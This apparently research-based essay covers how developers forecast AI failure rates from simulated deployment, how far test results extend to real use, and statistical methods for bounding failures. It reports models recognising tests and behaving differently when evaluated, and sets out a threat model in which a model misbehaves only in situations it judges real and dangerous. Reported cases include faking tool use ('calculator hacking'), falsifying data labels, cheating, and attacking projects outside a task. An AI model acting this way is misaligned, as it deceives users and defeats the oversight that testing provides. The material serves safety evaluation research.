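The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 with GPT-5.4. The 20 categories included forbidden content, such as hate speech, and misaligned behaviour, such as inventing the results of a web search. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts before release, then revised them after release when it had made the simulation more realistic. The team didn't look at the actual rates until after the revision, so it couldn't adjust the forecasts to match them.

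The team left out business accounts, OpenAI's own staff, the coding agent Codex and products that other companies build on the models. It also left out Temporary Chats, conversations with attached files, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The results therefore describe ordinary consumer chat. People who choose a Temporary Chat may ask about more sensitive things, and researchers can't tell from the remaining data how different these people are.

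### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues compared simulation with two simpler methods. In the first, they used OpenAI's Challenging Prompts tests, which consist of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. In the second, they assumed the new model would fail exactly as often as the old one.

Simulation was better than the Challenging Prompts at predicting whether a failure would become more or less common. Between successive releases, 13 rates of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Simulation predicted the direction of 12 (92%), and the Challenging Prompts predicted seven (54%). Three of the five cases that only simulation got right concerned extremist content. None of the models had failed the Challenging Prompts on extremism, so those tests showed no change, even when the rate in use rose about 18-fold between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. For the 14 smaller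 changes, both methods were little better than chance, with simulation getting eight directions right and the Challenging Prompts nine.

Assuming no change was a stronger baseline. The team scored each method on GPT-5.4 by the probability its forecasts gave the observed counts. Simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average. If the two methods were equally good, simulation would do at least this well 66% of the time by chance (p = 0.66). An earlier result of p = 0.20 was wrong because one of GPT-5.2's rates had been miscopied, which made the no-change method look worse than it was.

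| Failures per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

A few categories largely determine the average score, so the overall result is weak evidence about which method will do better next time. Simulation gained about as much on lying about tools as it lost on fabricated facts. Most of its remaining deficit came from calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Simulation had the smaller error in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 and in three of the nine that changed less, but the developer doesn't know before a release which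 rates will change.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 for its forecasts across all three releases. The forecasts had a correlation of 0.91 with the actual rates on a logarithmic scale, but some failures are about 100 times as common as others, so any method that ranked them roughly correctly would also have a high correlation.

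The direction of the errors also matters for safety, and all five GPT-5.4 forecasts that missed by more than a factor of two were too low. Even excluding calculator hacking, a developer would have had to multiply the forecasts by about 3.5 to get upper limits that held in every other category.

### Changed conversations and an imperfect environment

A forecast can be wrong because users changed what they wrote, or because the simulation didn't reproduce the conditions the released model works in. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 on conversations people had with it after release, which gave them three rates to compare.

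- The original forecast came from GPT-5.4's replies to conversations with GPT-5.2.
- The second simulation used GPT-5.4's replies to conversations with GPT-5.4. It differs from the forecast only in the conversations.
- The actual rate came from GPT-5.4's replies to real users. It differs from the second simulation only in the environment, meaning the software and tools around the model.

Suppose these rates are 10, 15 and 30 per 100,000. The change in conversations then accounts for a factor of 1.5 and the environment for a factor of 2, so the actual rate is three times the forecast. The two errors can also cancel. If the actual rate were 10, the forecast would be exactly right despite both errors.

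The environment mattered more for the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst GPT-5.4 forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The team suspects that the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the simulated replies and the software that serves users, and has since fixed it. Tools also make simulation harder, because a web search may return different results when the simulation repeats it weeks later.

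The factor of 2.5 is the study's most direct evidence that recent use resembled future use, but some kinds of input could still have become more than 2.5 times as common. For example, requests about a new film might have become 100 times as common without affecting any failure rate, if the model handled them well.

Tool results are part of the input x, so unrealistic ones are another difference between P and Q, but engineers can reduce this difference. The team tried this with about 120,000 Codex tasks from OpenAI's staff. Another language model simulated the tools so that the unreleased model couldn't damage live systems. A judge then compared real and simulated continuations side by side. When the simulating model had no extra information, the judge mistook the simulated continuation for the real one only 11.6% of the time. When it had the original conversation, a copy of the code as it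 was at the time, records of past tool results and read-only access to network services, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

### Forecasts from older public conversations

Outside researchers can't see OpenAI's logs, so the team also tried the method on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public dataset. These conversations predate current use by two to three years, which makes them a harder test of whether past use resembles future use.

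Forecasts from WildChat were less accurate than those from recent OpenAI conversations, with an average error of a factor of 2.44 compared with 1.75. They were still informative, correctly predicting which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the comparison to five models and 19 categories. It found that 95% of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the actual rate, so when the forecast was ten failures per 100,000 replies, the actual rate could easily be one or 100. The old conversations did trigger calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to that in real use, although the behaviour didn't exist when people wrote them.

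WildChat predicted failures much less accurately in six categories that mostly concern tools and longer tasks, such as promising to keep working in the background. By Sheahan and Carroll's raw measure, the errors in these categories were about 37 times as large as in the others. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations contained at most two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting. The conversations' age seems to have mattered less than their lack of anything resembling agentic work. A larger sample of WildChat could not fill this gap in support overlap.

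### How far the assumption held

For common failures in consumer chat, the assumption held roughly from one release to the next similar one. A developer can learn from past conversations whether a model will lie about tools twice in 1,000 replies or twice in 100,000. The study gives much less support to forecasts about longer periods, new uses or rare failures.

The GPT-5.4 rates came from only two weeks of use, starting a week after release. Over longer periods, Williams and colleagues found that failure rates often changed more while a model was in use than when a new model replaced it. Some of this variation may come from system prompt updates, which the team couldn't separate from changes in what people asked. Either way, a forecast that was accurate in March could be wrong by June even if the weights stayed the same. The team used conversations from a long period and later concluded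 that using only the most recent ones might have worked better.

Past conversations leave a larger gap when a model gains a new ability, such as the web browser in the earlier example. Williams and colleagues say their results are not evidence of robustness to a sudden change in what a model can do.

Simulations can miss rare failures because they sample too few conversations. OpenAI says that in these experiments the method couldn't measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million, but it would occur about 100 times in a billion conversations. Oversampling risky conversations and reweighting the results would help only with risks that arise in conversations like those in the logs.

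The search for unknown kinds of misaligned behaviour has a similar limit. The team found no new kind in 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4 after release. A kind that occurred in 0.00286% of conversations would appear about 20 times in a sample that size, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. If there were at most ten new kinds, and the search would catch any that appeared at least ten times, the team could rule out new kinds above that rate with 95% confidence. There is little evidence that the search works this well. In retrospect, simulation would have revealed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, but that is a single, fairly common behaviour that the team already knew about.

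### Models that recognise tests

Past conversations also look more real than prompts that testers write. Suppose a model behaves better when its input looks like a test. Then whatever makes an input x look like a test is a feature that changes the failure probability f(x). If every test input has this feature and no real input does, no test input matches real use on a feature that affects failure.

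Williams and colleagues measured how easily GPT-5.2 could tell real use from tests. They showed a separate copy of the model complete records of conversations and tasks, and asked it to classify each as one or the other. They also searched the reasoning GPT-5.2 had written while producing those records for statements that it was in a test of its alignment, and for any reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor it.

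| Source of the records | Classified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentioned an alignment test | Reasoning about grading or monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| Tests of ability | 98.9–100% | 0% | 0.8–29% |

Scheming means deceiving people to pursue a hidden goal, and reward hacking means getting a good score without doing the task as intended. The model recognised nearly all the conventional tests, largely from their format, such as exam-style questions. It also mistook 5.38% of real conversations for tests. In some of these, people were checking what the model could do or asking for help with schoolwork.

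A model that can recognise tests when asked may not do so unprompted, and recognising one may not change its behaviour. If a model recognised 99% of the inputs in a conventional test of 3,000, it would classify only about 30 as real use. If its behaviour depended on that classification, a test with no failures would give an upper bound of 9.5%, instead of 0.1%, on the failure rate for inputs it classifies as real. Restoring the 0.1% bound would take about 300,000 inputs, and no number would be enough if the model recognised every test input.

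Simulated conversations do much better on this measure. The similar rates of 5.12% and 5.38% mean that the model is about equally likely to call a simulated or a real conversation a test, but it may still be able to tell them apart. Newer models also seem more suspicious. In a simulation of Codex tasks, OpenAI found signs that GPT-6 Astra suspected a test in 9.6% of its runs, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. The last comparison is imprecise because the original traffic came from several models. OpenAI puts more weight on a side-by-side test in which a judge mistook the simulated run for the real one 42.6% of the time.

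Astra received 53% fewer flags than Sol for serious misaligned behaviour, and 57% fewer after OpenAI removed the tasks in which either model's reasoning showed suspicion. This is some evidence that the improvement is real, but the filtering doesn't remove tasks where a model was suspicious and didn't write it down.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Six models that OpenAI studied behaved worse in safety tests than in real use, although the natural worry is that models will do the reverse. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how these models, acting as agents, responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in the tests with how they handled comparable decisions in real use.

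Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models. Telling a model that the task was a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for changed its results substantially, and telling it the wrong purpose changed them just as clearly in the opposite direction. The gap between testing and real use was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrong. For example, a model might mistake a test of whether it respects a restriction for a test of whether it can finish the task.

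*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a different result from a small experiment with Anthropic's models, in a single environment with a planted opportunity to cheat. Adding a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark lowered Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, while the older Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative. If Fable 5.2's cheating differed as much between a test and real use, the test would understate it by a factor of almost five, whereas Hsu and Arnesen's tests overstated failures. A developer therefore can't correct for test recognition with the same adjustment for every model.

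In the automated audits described in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, reviewers used tools that read the model's internal states, and a judge decided whether those states had influenced its behaviour. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), awareness of being tested appeared to shape a concrete choice in 43% of the audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. As cheema objects, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether those choices made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much. If such an audit found no failures, and the other 57% of transcripts would have been the same without any awareness, the failure rate of a model unaware of being tested in the same situations could be anywhere from 0 to 43%.

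Apollo Research, an outside company that tests models for deception, similarly said that the low rates of misbehaviour it found in GPT-6 Astra were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment. Astra falsified data labels in only 17 of 10,000 runs of one task, but across Apollo's tests its reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo based its conclusion on this awareness and on having had only three days to test the model.

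Failures can also be harder to interpret when a model suspects that its environment is simulated. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated cybersecurity challenges and found that it sometimes attacked open-source projects outside the task. It did so in 60 of 499 samples when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in two of 500 when they forbade it more explicitly. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated. If it attacks only when it correctly believes that nothing is real, these results are weaker evidence of what it would do in real use. But the institute notes that in earlier security incidents, models from other companies had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they acted outside their instructions.

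The trend continued with GPT-6.2 Astra. According to the summary of its system card in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the model showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and had similar results on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading over time, and concludes that similar scores mean alignment is getting worse. This follows if growing awareness makes models look safer than they are. Hsu and Arnesen's results suggest that it can also make them look less safe, so alignment could have changed in either direction despite similar scores.

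### Why harmless tests may always differ from dangerous use

Tests have to be harmless, but a useful agent needs some power to affect the world, so its failures in real use can do harm. Testers can make their tests more realistic, but they may never be able to remove this difference, which AI safety researchers call the safe-to-dangerous shift. A sufficiently capable model might work out whether its actions could have serious consequences, and so whether it was being tested.

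The model wouldn't have to recognise real situations every time. Suppose it recognised some dangerous situations as real and misbehaved only in those, and these situations made up 0.1% of its use. Every harmless test would miss the problem. The deployment failure rate would rise by at most 0.1 percentage points, but each of those failures could do serious damage.

Checking whether an unreleased model can tell tests from real use runs into the same difficulty. Testers could build one environment that looks like a test and another that looks like real use, then compare the model's behaviour in the two. But both would have to be harmless, so a capable model could correctly recognise both as tests and behave well in both.

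Tests and dangerous situations differ, but a model can respond only to differences that show up in its input. If a harmless simulation gives the model exactly the same input as a dangerous situation, its failure probability f(x) is the same in both. For a single chat reply, a developer can achieve this by replaying the whole conversation under the same system prompt, because the text is identical whether or not a person will read the answer. An agent is harder to simulate because it may make hundreds of tool calls, and each result has to be consistent with everything the agent has done so far.

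Today's models also have a limited ability to detect simulations, so testers might be able to show that a particular model can't tell a good simulation from real use. The 42.6% result for Astra is encouraging because it means the judge picked out the real run only 57.4% of the time. But that judge was GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model than Astra, and an average over ordinary coding tasks doesn't show how often a model could recognise the few situations where misbehaviour would do the most harm.

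Only real use can provide direct evidence about behaviour in dangerous situations. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines simulation with monitoring of the company's internal deployments. Monitoring can reveal a gap between behaviour in tests and in real use, but not necessarily its cause. GPT-5.4's calculator hacking was 21 times as common in real use as in simulation, and the team attributes most of that gap to a faulty environment. A model that recognised the simulation and behaved better in it could have produced the same gap.

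## Claims that finite testing can support

Developers can make useful claims from finite tests if they limit each claim to the inputs they tested or state the assumption that extends it to real use. They can also restrict what the model answers, take a random sample of real use, or look for evidence other than test results.

### Rates and single failures

The simplest claim is a failure rate on a described test distribution, such as "the model fails on at most 0.1% of requests drawn from our August logs, at 95% confidence". It requires independent draws, a fixed model and a grader with known error rates. The developer also has to explain where the inputs came from, or readers can't judge whether the rate is relevant to their own use.

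When experts wrote the inputs by hand, the developer should report the rate on that fixed list separately from any estimate for similar prompts. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) recommends generalised linear mixed models for this kind of analysis. These can treat each question's difficulty as a random draw from a wider population, but they give no estimate for prompts outside that population. NIST, which published the work, illustrates the approach with 22 language models on three benchmarks and reports that in many cases it measures uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

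To claim that a model can fail in a certain way, a developer needs only one correctly graded failure, with a record of the complete input and the model's settings. Rerunning the input shows how often it causes the failure. If 20 of 100 runs fail, the input's failure probability, f(x), is at least 13% at 95% confidence. The failure rate in use also depends on how often people send such inputs.

### Naming the permitted shift

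A developer who wants to bound the failure rate in real use can state how far use may differ from the test. A safety report might put it like this:

> Version 3.1, with system prompt B, answered 30,000 requests drawn at random from the July logs, and the grader flagged no failures. The failure rate from September to November is at most 0.13%, at 95% confidence, if three assumptions hold: the grader catches at least 80% of failures, no kind of request listed in the appendix is more than ten times as common from September to November as in July, and the model fails on each kind no more often than it did in July.

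The zero-failure bound for 30,000 trials is 0.01%. Dividing by 0.8 allows for the failures the grader misses, and multiplying by ten allows for the shift in usage. The resulting limit is 0.125%. Readers who think a kind of request might become 100 times as common can multiply by 100 instead of ten, which gives 1.25%. If up to 0.5% of requests might be of kinds that the appendix doesn't list, the limit rises from 0.125% to 0.63%.

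The developer should also give a reason for choosing ten, such as the largest rise in any kind of request over the previous year. In December it can check the logs to see whether any kind rose by more. Checking the third assumption takes more work, because someone has to grade responses from the later period. If either assumption turns out false, readers know that the 0.13% no longer applies.

### Refusing unfamiliar inputs

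A developer can have the system refuse inputs unlike the tested ones, instead of assuming that real inputs will resemble them. Suppose a shop tests its chatbot on refund requests, but 10% of real requests are about something else. A filter that blocks 98% of those lets through the rest, which make up 0.2% of all requests. The model might fail on every one of them, so the limit on the overall failure rate is 0.2% plus the limit for refund requests. If the chatbot passes 30,000 tests without a failure, and no kind of refund request is more than ten times as common in real use as in the tests, the overall limit is about 0.3%. Without the filter, it would be about 10%.

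This calculation depends on the 98% figure, which the shop has to measure on off-topic requests that resemble the real ones, so the filter is also subject to distribution shift.

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) proves that a procedure allowed to decline to predict on some inputs can guarantee few errors under any deployment distribution. The procedure receives n graded inputs from the test distribution P and n ungraded inputs from the deployment distribution Q. It also needs a known class of rules, one of which correctly predicts every grade. For a safety test, each rule would predict which inputs make the model fail.

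1. Pick a rule h that fits all the graded inputs. After a clean test, this could be "the model never fails".
2. Look for another rule in the class that agrees with h on every graded input but disagrees with it on more than a share ε of the real inputs, counting only those not yet refused.
3. Refuse every input on which the two rules disagree.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no such rule remains.

The proof that h makes few errors relies on the true rule being in the class and agreeing with h on all the graded inputs. If the system accepted h's errors on more than a share ε of the real inputs, the true rule would qualify in step 2, so the procedure would not have stopped. Each round refuses more than a share ε of the real sample, so the procedure can run for at most 1/ε rounds.

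The full theorem extends this to future inputs. With probability at least 1 - δ, accepted inputs on which h is wrong make up at most 2ε of real use, and the procedure refuses at most a share ε of inputs from P, where

ε = √(8d ln(2n)/n) + 8 ln(16/δ)/n

and d is the VC dimension of the class. If d is 10, a million graded inputs and a million ungraded ones give an error limit of 6.8% at 95% confidence. A limit of 0.1% would take about 7.5 billion of each. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better for every class. Reducing the combined rate of errors and refusals by a factor of ten can take about 100 times as much data, compared with about ten times when P and Q are the same.

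The procedure may refuse a large share of real use, or all of it if P and Q don't overlap. Where they overlap, the share it refuses is limited. In the example with a million inputs, the procedure refuses at most 3.4% of inputs from P, so refused inputs that are at most five times as common in use as in the test make up at most 17% of real use.

The procedure needs the ungraded real inputs because an attacker who finds one error can repeat it. A single copy may look ordinary, but many copies close together are suspicious. In an experiment on handwritten letters, Goldwasser and colleagues trained a classifier on lower-case letters and then mixed in capitals. Most of the inputs that a variant of the procedure refused were capitals. In a separate trial with repeated errors, most of the inputs it refused were those errors.

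#### Certifying a whole deployment or declining

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, study procedures that make one decision about the whole deployment. Such a procedure receives graded inputs from P and ungraded inputs from Q, then either certifies a classifier or declines. It has to meet two conditions, each with high probability:

- Soundness: if it certifies a classifier, the classifier's error on Q is at most ε.
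- Completeness: if P and Q are the same, it certifies.

Completeness rules out a procedure that always declines, which would be sound but useless. But it still allows a procedure to decline at the slightest difference between P and Q. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) includes a theorem for procedures that must tolerate small shifts. A tolerance of θ adds 4√θ to the certified error, or 40 percentage points when θ is 1%.

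One method averages each feature, and each product of up to k features, over the real inputs, and declines if any average differs too much from its value under P. This works when the true rule lies between two polynomials of degree k that are close together on average. With 1,000 features and k = 4, there are about 42 billion averages to compare.

Klivans and colleagues give algorithms for several simple classes, including half-spaces and decision trees, usually assuming that the features in P follow a bell curve or are independent fair coin flips. For some others, they prove that any certifying procedure takes time exponential in the number of features, even though ordinary learning is faster.

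When no rule in the class is perfect, the certified error includes a multiple of λ, the best rule's error on P plus its error on Q. Klivans and colleagues prove that this dependence on λ is unavoidable. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, points out that the usual guarantee is loose even without a shift. If the best rule is wrong on 1% of inputs and P equals Q, the certified error is about 3%. A new training objective reduces it to λ, which is 2% here. But without graded real inputs to estimate λ, the developer may hold a valid certificate and not know what error rate it guarantees.

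#### Whether these guarantees reach language models

These results don't yet give a failure-rate bound for a language model, because they require a simple, known class of rules that contains a good rule for predicting the model's failures, and nobody has established such a class for open-ended requests. Even a nearly correct rule isn't enough to guarantee very low rates. Goldwasser and colleagues show that if the best rule is wrong on a share η of inputs, nobody can guarantee a combined rate of errors and refusals much below √η, which is 1% when η is 0.01%.

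Unlike an ordinary learner, a safety tester can run the model on any input. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) shows that this advantage can matter. Without assumptions about P, certifying half-spaces is at least as hard as a long-standing open problem in learning theory. But a learner who can ask for the label of any chosen input can learn half-spaces efficiently and refuse unfamiliar inputs one at a time, whatever P and Q are. However, a half-space is a far simpler rule than anyone would expect a language model's failures to follow.

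*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a method of abstaining that applies to language models. It combines k models, and the developer believes at least s of them are safe. In each round, the method picks a model at random, has it write a response, and calculates how likely each of the k models was to write that response. It accepts the response with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these likelihoods divided by the average of all k. If it accepts no response in R rounds, it abstains.

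The combined system is therefore unlikely to return a response that only one model would write. For every prompt, its probability of returning an unsafe response is at most R times the average for the s safest models. Suppose two of three models each have a one-in-a-million chance of an unsafe response to some prompt, and R is 10. The combined system's chance is at most one in 100,000, even if the third model is malicious. This bound holds for each prompt separately, so it requires no assumption about Q.

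The method needs at least two models that are safe on the given prompt, a requirement that can fail because the same jailbreak often works on several models. The safe models must also give similar probabilities to the same responses. Kalai and colleagues call this a crucial limitation because even harmless language models may overlap very little in the responses they are likely to give. If each round has a 5% chance of accepting a response, ten rounds end without an answer 60% of the time. Fifty rounds reduce that to 8% but raise the upper limit on the probability of an unsafe answer to one in 20,000.

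*Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) has models abstain when they are likely to be wrong, and gives finite-sample guarantees on how often a model answers and how often its answers are correct. Such guarantees normally assume that later questions come from the same distribution as the calibration questions, so they don't remove the need to connect the test distribution to future usage.

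### Sampling a limited release

A developer can also release the model to a limited group and grade a random sample of their conversations. Suppose invited users have two million conversations with a model in October, and graders find no failures in a random sample of 6,000. If the graders catch every failure in the sample, the failure rate across all two million is at most 0.05%, at 95% confidence, which could still mean 1,000 failures. If they had found three failures, the limit would be 0.13%, or about 2,600 conversations.

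This claim needs no assumption about how October's use relates to an earlier test, because the sample comes from October's use itself. Unlike replayed conversations, the sampled conversations also include users' reactions to the new model's own replies. But every conversation must have had an equal chance of selection. If the developer can't read private chats, the claim doesn't cover them.

The claim also covers only those users in that month. Suppose the invited users were all programmers, and after the full release in November, 20% of conversations are of kinds that those programmers never had. Even if the other 80% are like October's, the failure rate in November could be as high as about 20%.

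Inviting users at random from everyone on a waiting list would extend the claim to the whole list, but with a weaker bound. If 500 people have 12 conversations each and failures depend entirely on the user, the 6,000 conversations contain only 500 independent results. The upper bound on the failure rate for the average person on the list is then 0.6%. This bound still applies only to October, because the month was not chosen at random.

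After the full release, the developer can keep grading, say, 3,000 random conversations a week. If the failure rate jumps to 1%, the next sample will contain about 30 failures. But each weekly bound applies only to a week that has already passed, and a failure that occurs once in a million conversations will probably never appear in the samples. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) say in a NIST report that best practices and validated methods for monitoring deployed AI are still at an early stage.

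Sampling real use also exposes real people to the failures. A shop might accept up to 1,000 cases of bad refund advice in a month while it measures the rate, but no developer should accept 1,000 cases of help with a biological weapon. For failures that serious, the developer needs strong evidence before the limited release begins.

### Proofs over all inputs

If someone proves that f(x) is at most 0.001% for every possible input, then p_Q is at most 0.001% whatever people send, because an average can't exceed the largest value being averaged. The proof doesn't depend on a test distribution, but it requires an exact definition of failure, which is hard to give for "harmful advice".

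Ordinary sampling also rules out a proof that a language model never fails. At each step, the model gives every word in its vocabulary a probability above zero, so it has some tiny chance of writing any given harmful text in response to any prompt. A proof must instead show that the probability of failure is always very small, or apply to a system that blocks some outputs.

Researchers have proved properties of small neural networks over whole ranges of inputs. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues did this for networks of 300 neurons, built for a prototype system that helps aircraft avoid collisions. Each network took only five numbers as input, such as the distance to the other aircraft. Later tools handle far larger networks, but they usually prove narrower claims. For example, a proof that small changes to one particular image won't change its label doesn't show how the network will label an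 image nobody checked.

Developers can often prove things more easily about the ordinary software around a model than about the model itself. If an agent's account has no permission to delete files and the operating system enforces this correctly, no prompt can make the agent delete one through that account. The developer can establish this without understanding the model. The proof doesn't cover other kinds of harm, such as overwriting a file with nonsense.

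The consensus sampling theorem also holds for all prompts, but it limits the combined system's risk only relative to the risk of its safest component models. Someone still has to show that those models are safe.

### Evidence from inside the model

A probe is a tool that reads a model's internal states. It might show that the model has entered an unsafe state even when its output looks normal. Srivastava, who proved the limits on testing outputs alone, also calculates how many samples a developer needs with a probe. The theorem concerns a model that has two internal states, one for trigger inputs and one for all others. The probe correctly identifies a share α₁ of trigger inputs and a share α₀ of other inputs, and its quality is γ = α₀ + α₁ - 1. To estimate the deployment failure rate to within e, with probability at least 1 - η, the theorem requires

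18 ln(12/η)/(γ²e²)

inputs from deployment and as many from the test. If both accuracies are 95%, an estimate to within one percentage point at 95% confidence takes about 1.2 million of each. An estimate to within a tenth of a point takes about 120 million of each.

The theorem assumes that the developer already has samples from deployment and knows the probe's accuracy there. A developer who could grade real responses directly would need only about 18,400 of them to estimate the failure rate to within one percentage point. A probe could still help if software is allowed to process users' conversations but people aren't allowed to read them. If the samples come from an earlier period, the total variation distance between that period's usage distribution and Q adds to the possible error.

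The proof also contains an error. Its formula for correcting the probe's mistakes gives wrong answers when trigger inputs are uncommon. Suppose 10% of inputs are triggers, the model fails on all of those and no others, and the probe classifies 90% of each kind correctly. The true failure rate is 10%, but the estimate settles at 1.2% however many samples the developer collects. The sample size also does not account for how rarely triggers appear in the test. If they make up one in 100,000 test inputs, 1.2 million inputs contain about 12, too few to measure the failure rate on triggers precisely.

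A better formula could fix the first problem, but a probe still reads a model's state only on the inputs that someone runs, so it can't reveal a trigger state that appears only on other inputs. Evidence from a model's internals can give a developer reason to believe that the model treats tested and untested inputs alike, but so far it doesn't replace a sample of real use.

### What official guidance asks for

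The European Commission's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to comply with the EU's AI Act, and its *Safety & Security Chapter* applies to the most advanced models. Companies that sign the chapter agree to ensure their evaluations have "external validity", meaning the results are a suitable proxy for the model's behavior outside the test. They may show this by documenting the test environment, how it differs from real conditions, and how varied it is. They also agree to test the model under its expected conditions of use, for example with equivalent tools, and to match likely attackers' skill at getting the most out of it.

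These requirements cover much of the information behind the sample statement for a safety report. But they don't require a numerical limit on the shift between test and use, or the failure rate that would follow from one. A company could document that its test contained no long software tasks, satisfy that part of the code, and still publish a failure rate that readers take to cover such tasks. The code mainly addresses large-scale dangers, such as help with biological weapons, for which the most a model can do often matters more than its average failure rate.

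NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which announced draft guidance in January 2026, states that benchmarks can't meet every evaluation goal. The draft covers choosing and running benchmarks, and analysing and reporting the results. In July, NAAIMES (2026), an international network of AI evaluators, published advice on automated tests that doesn't cover how to interpret the results. Someone who follows that advice may therefore run a sound test and still have to decide, without its help, what the result implies for real use.
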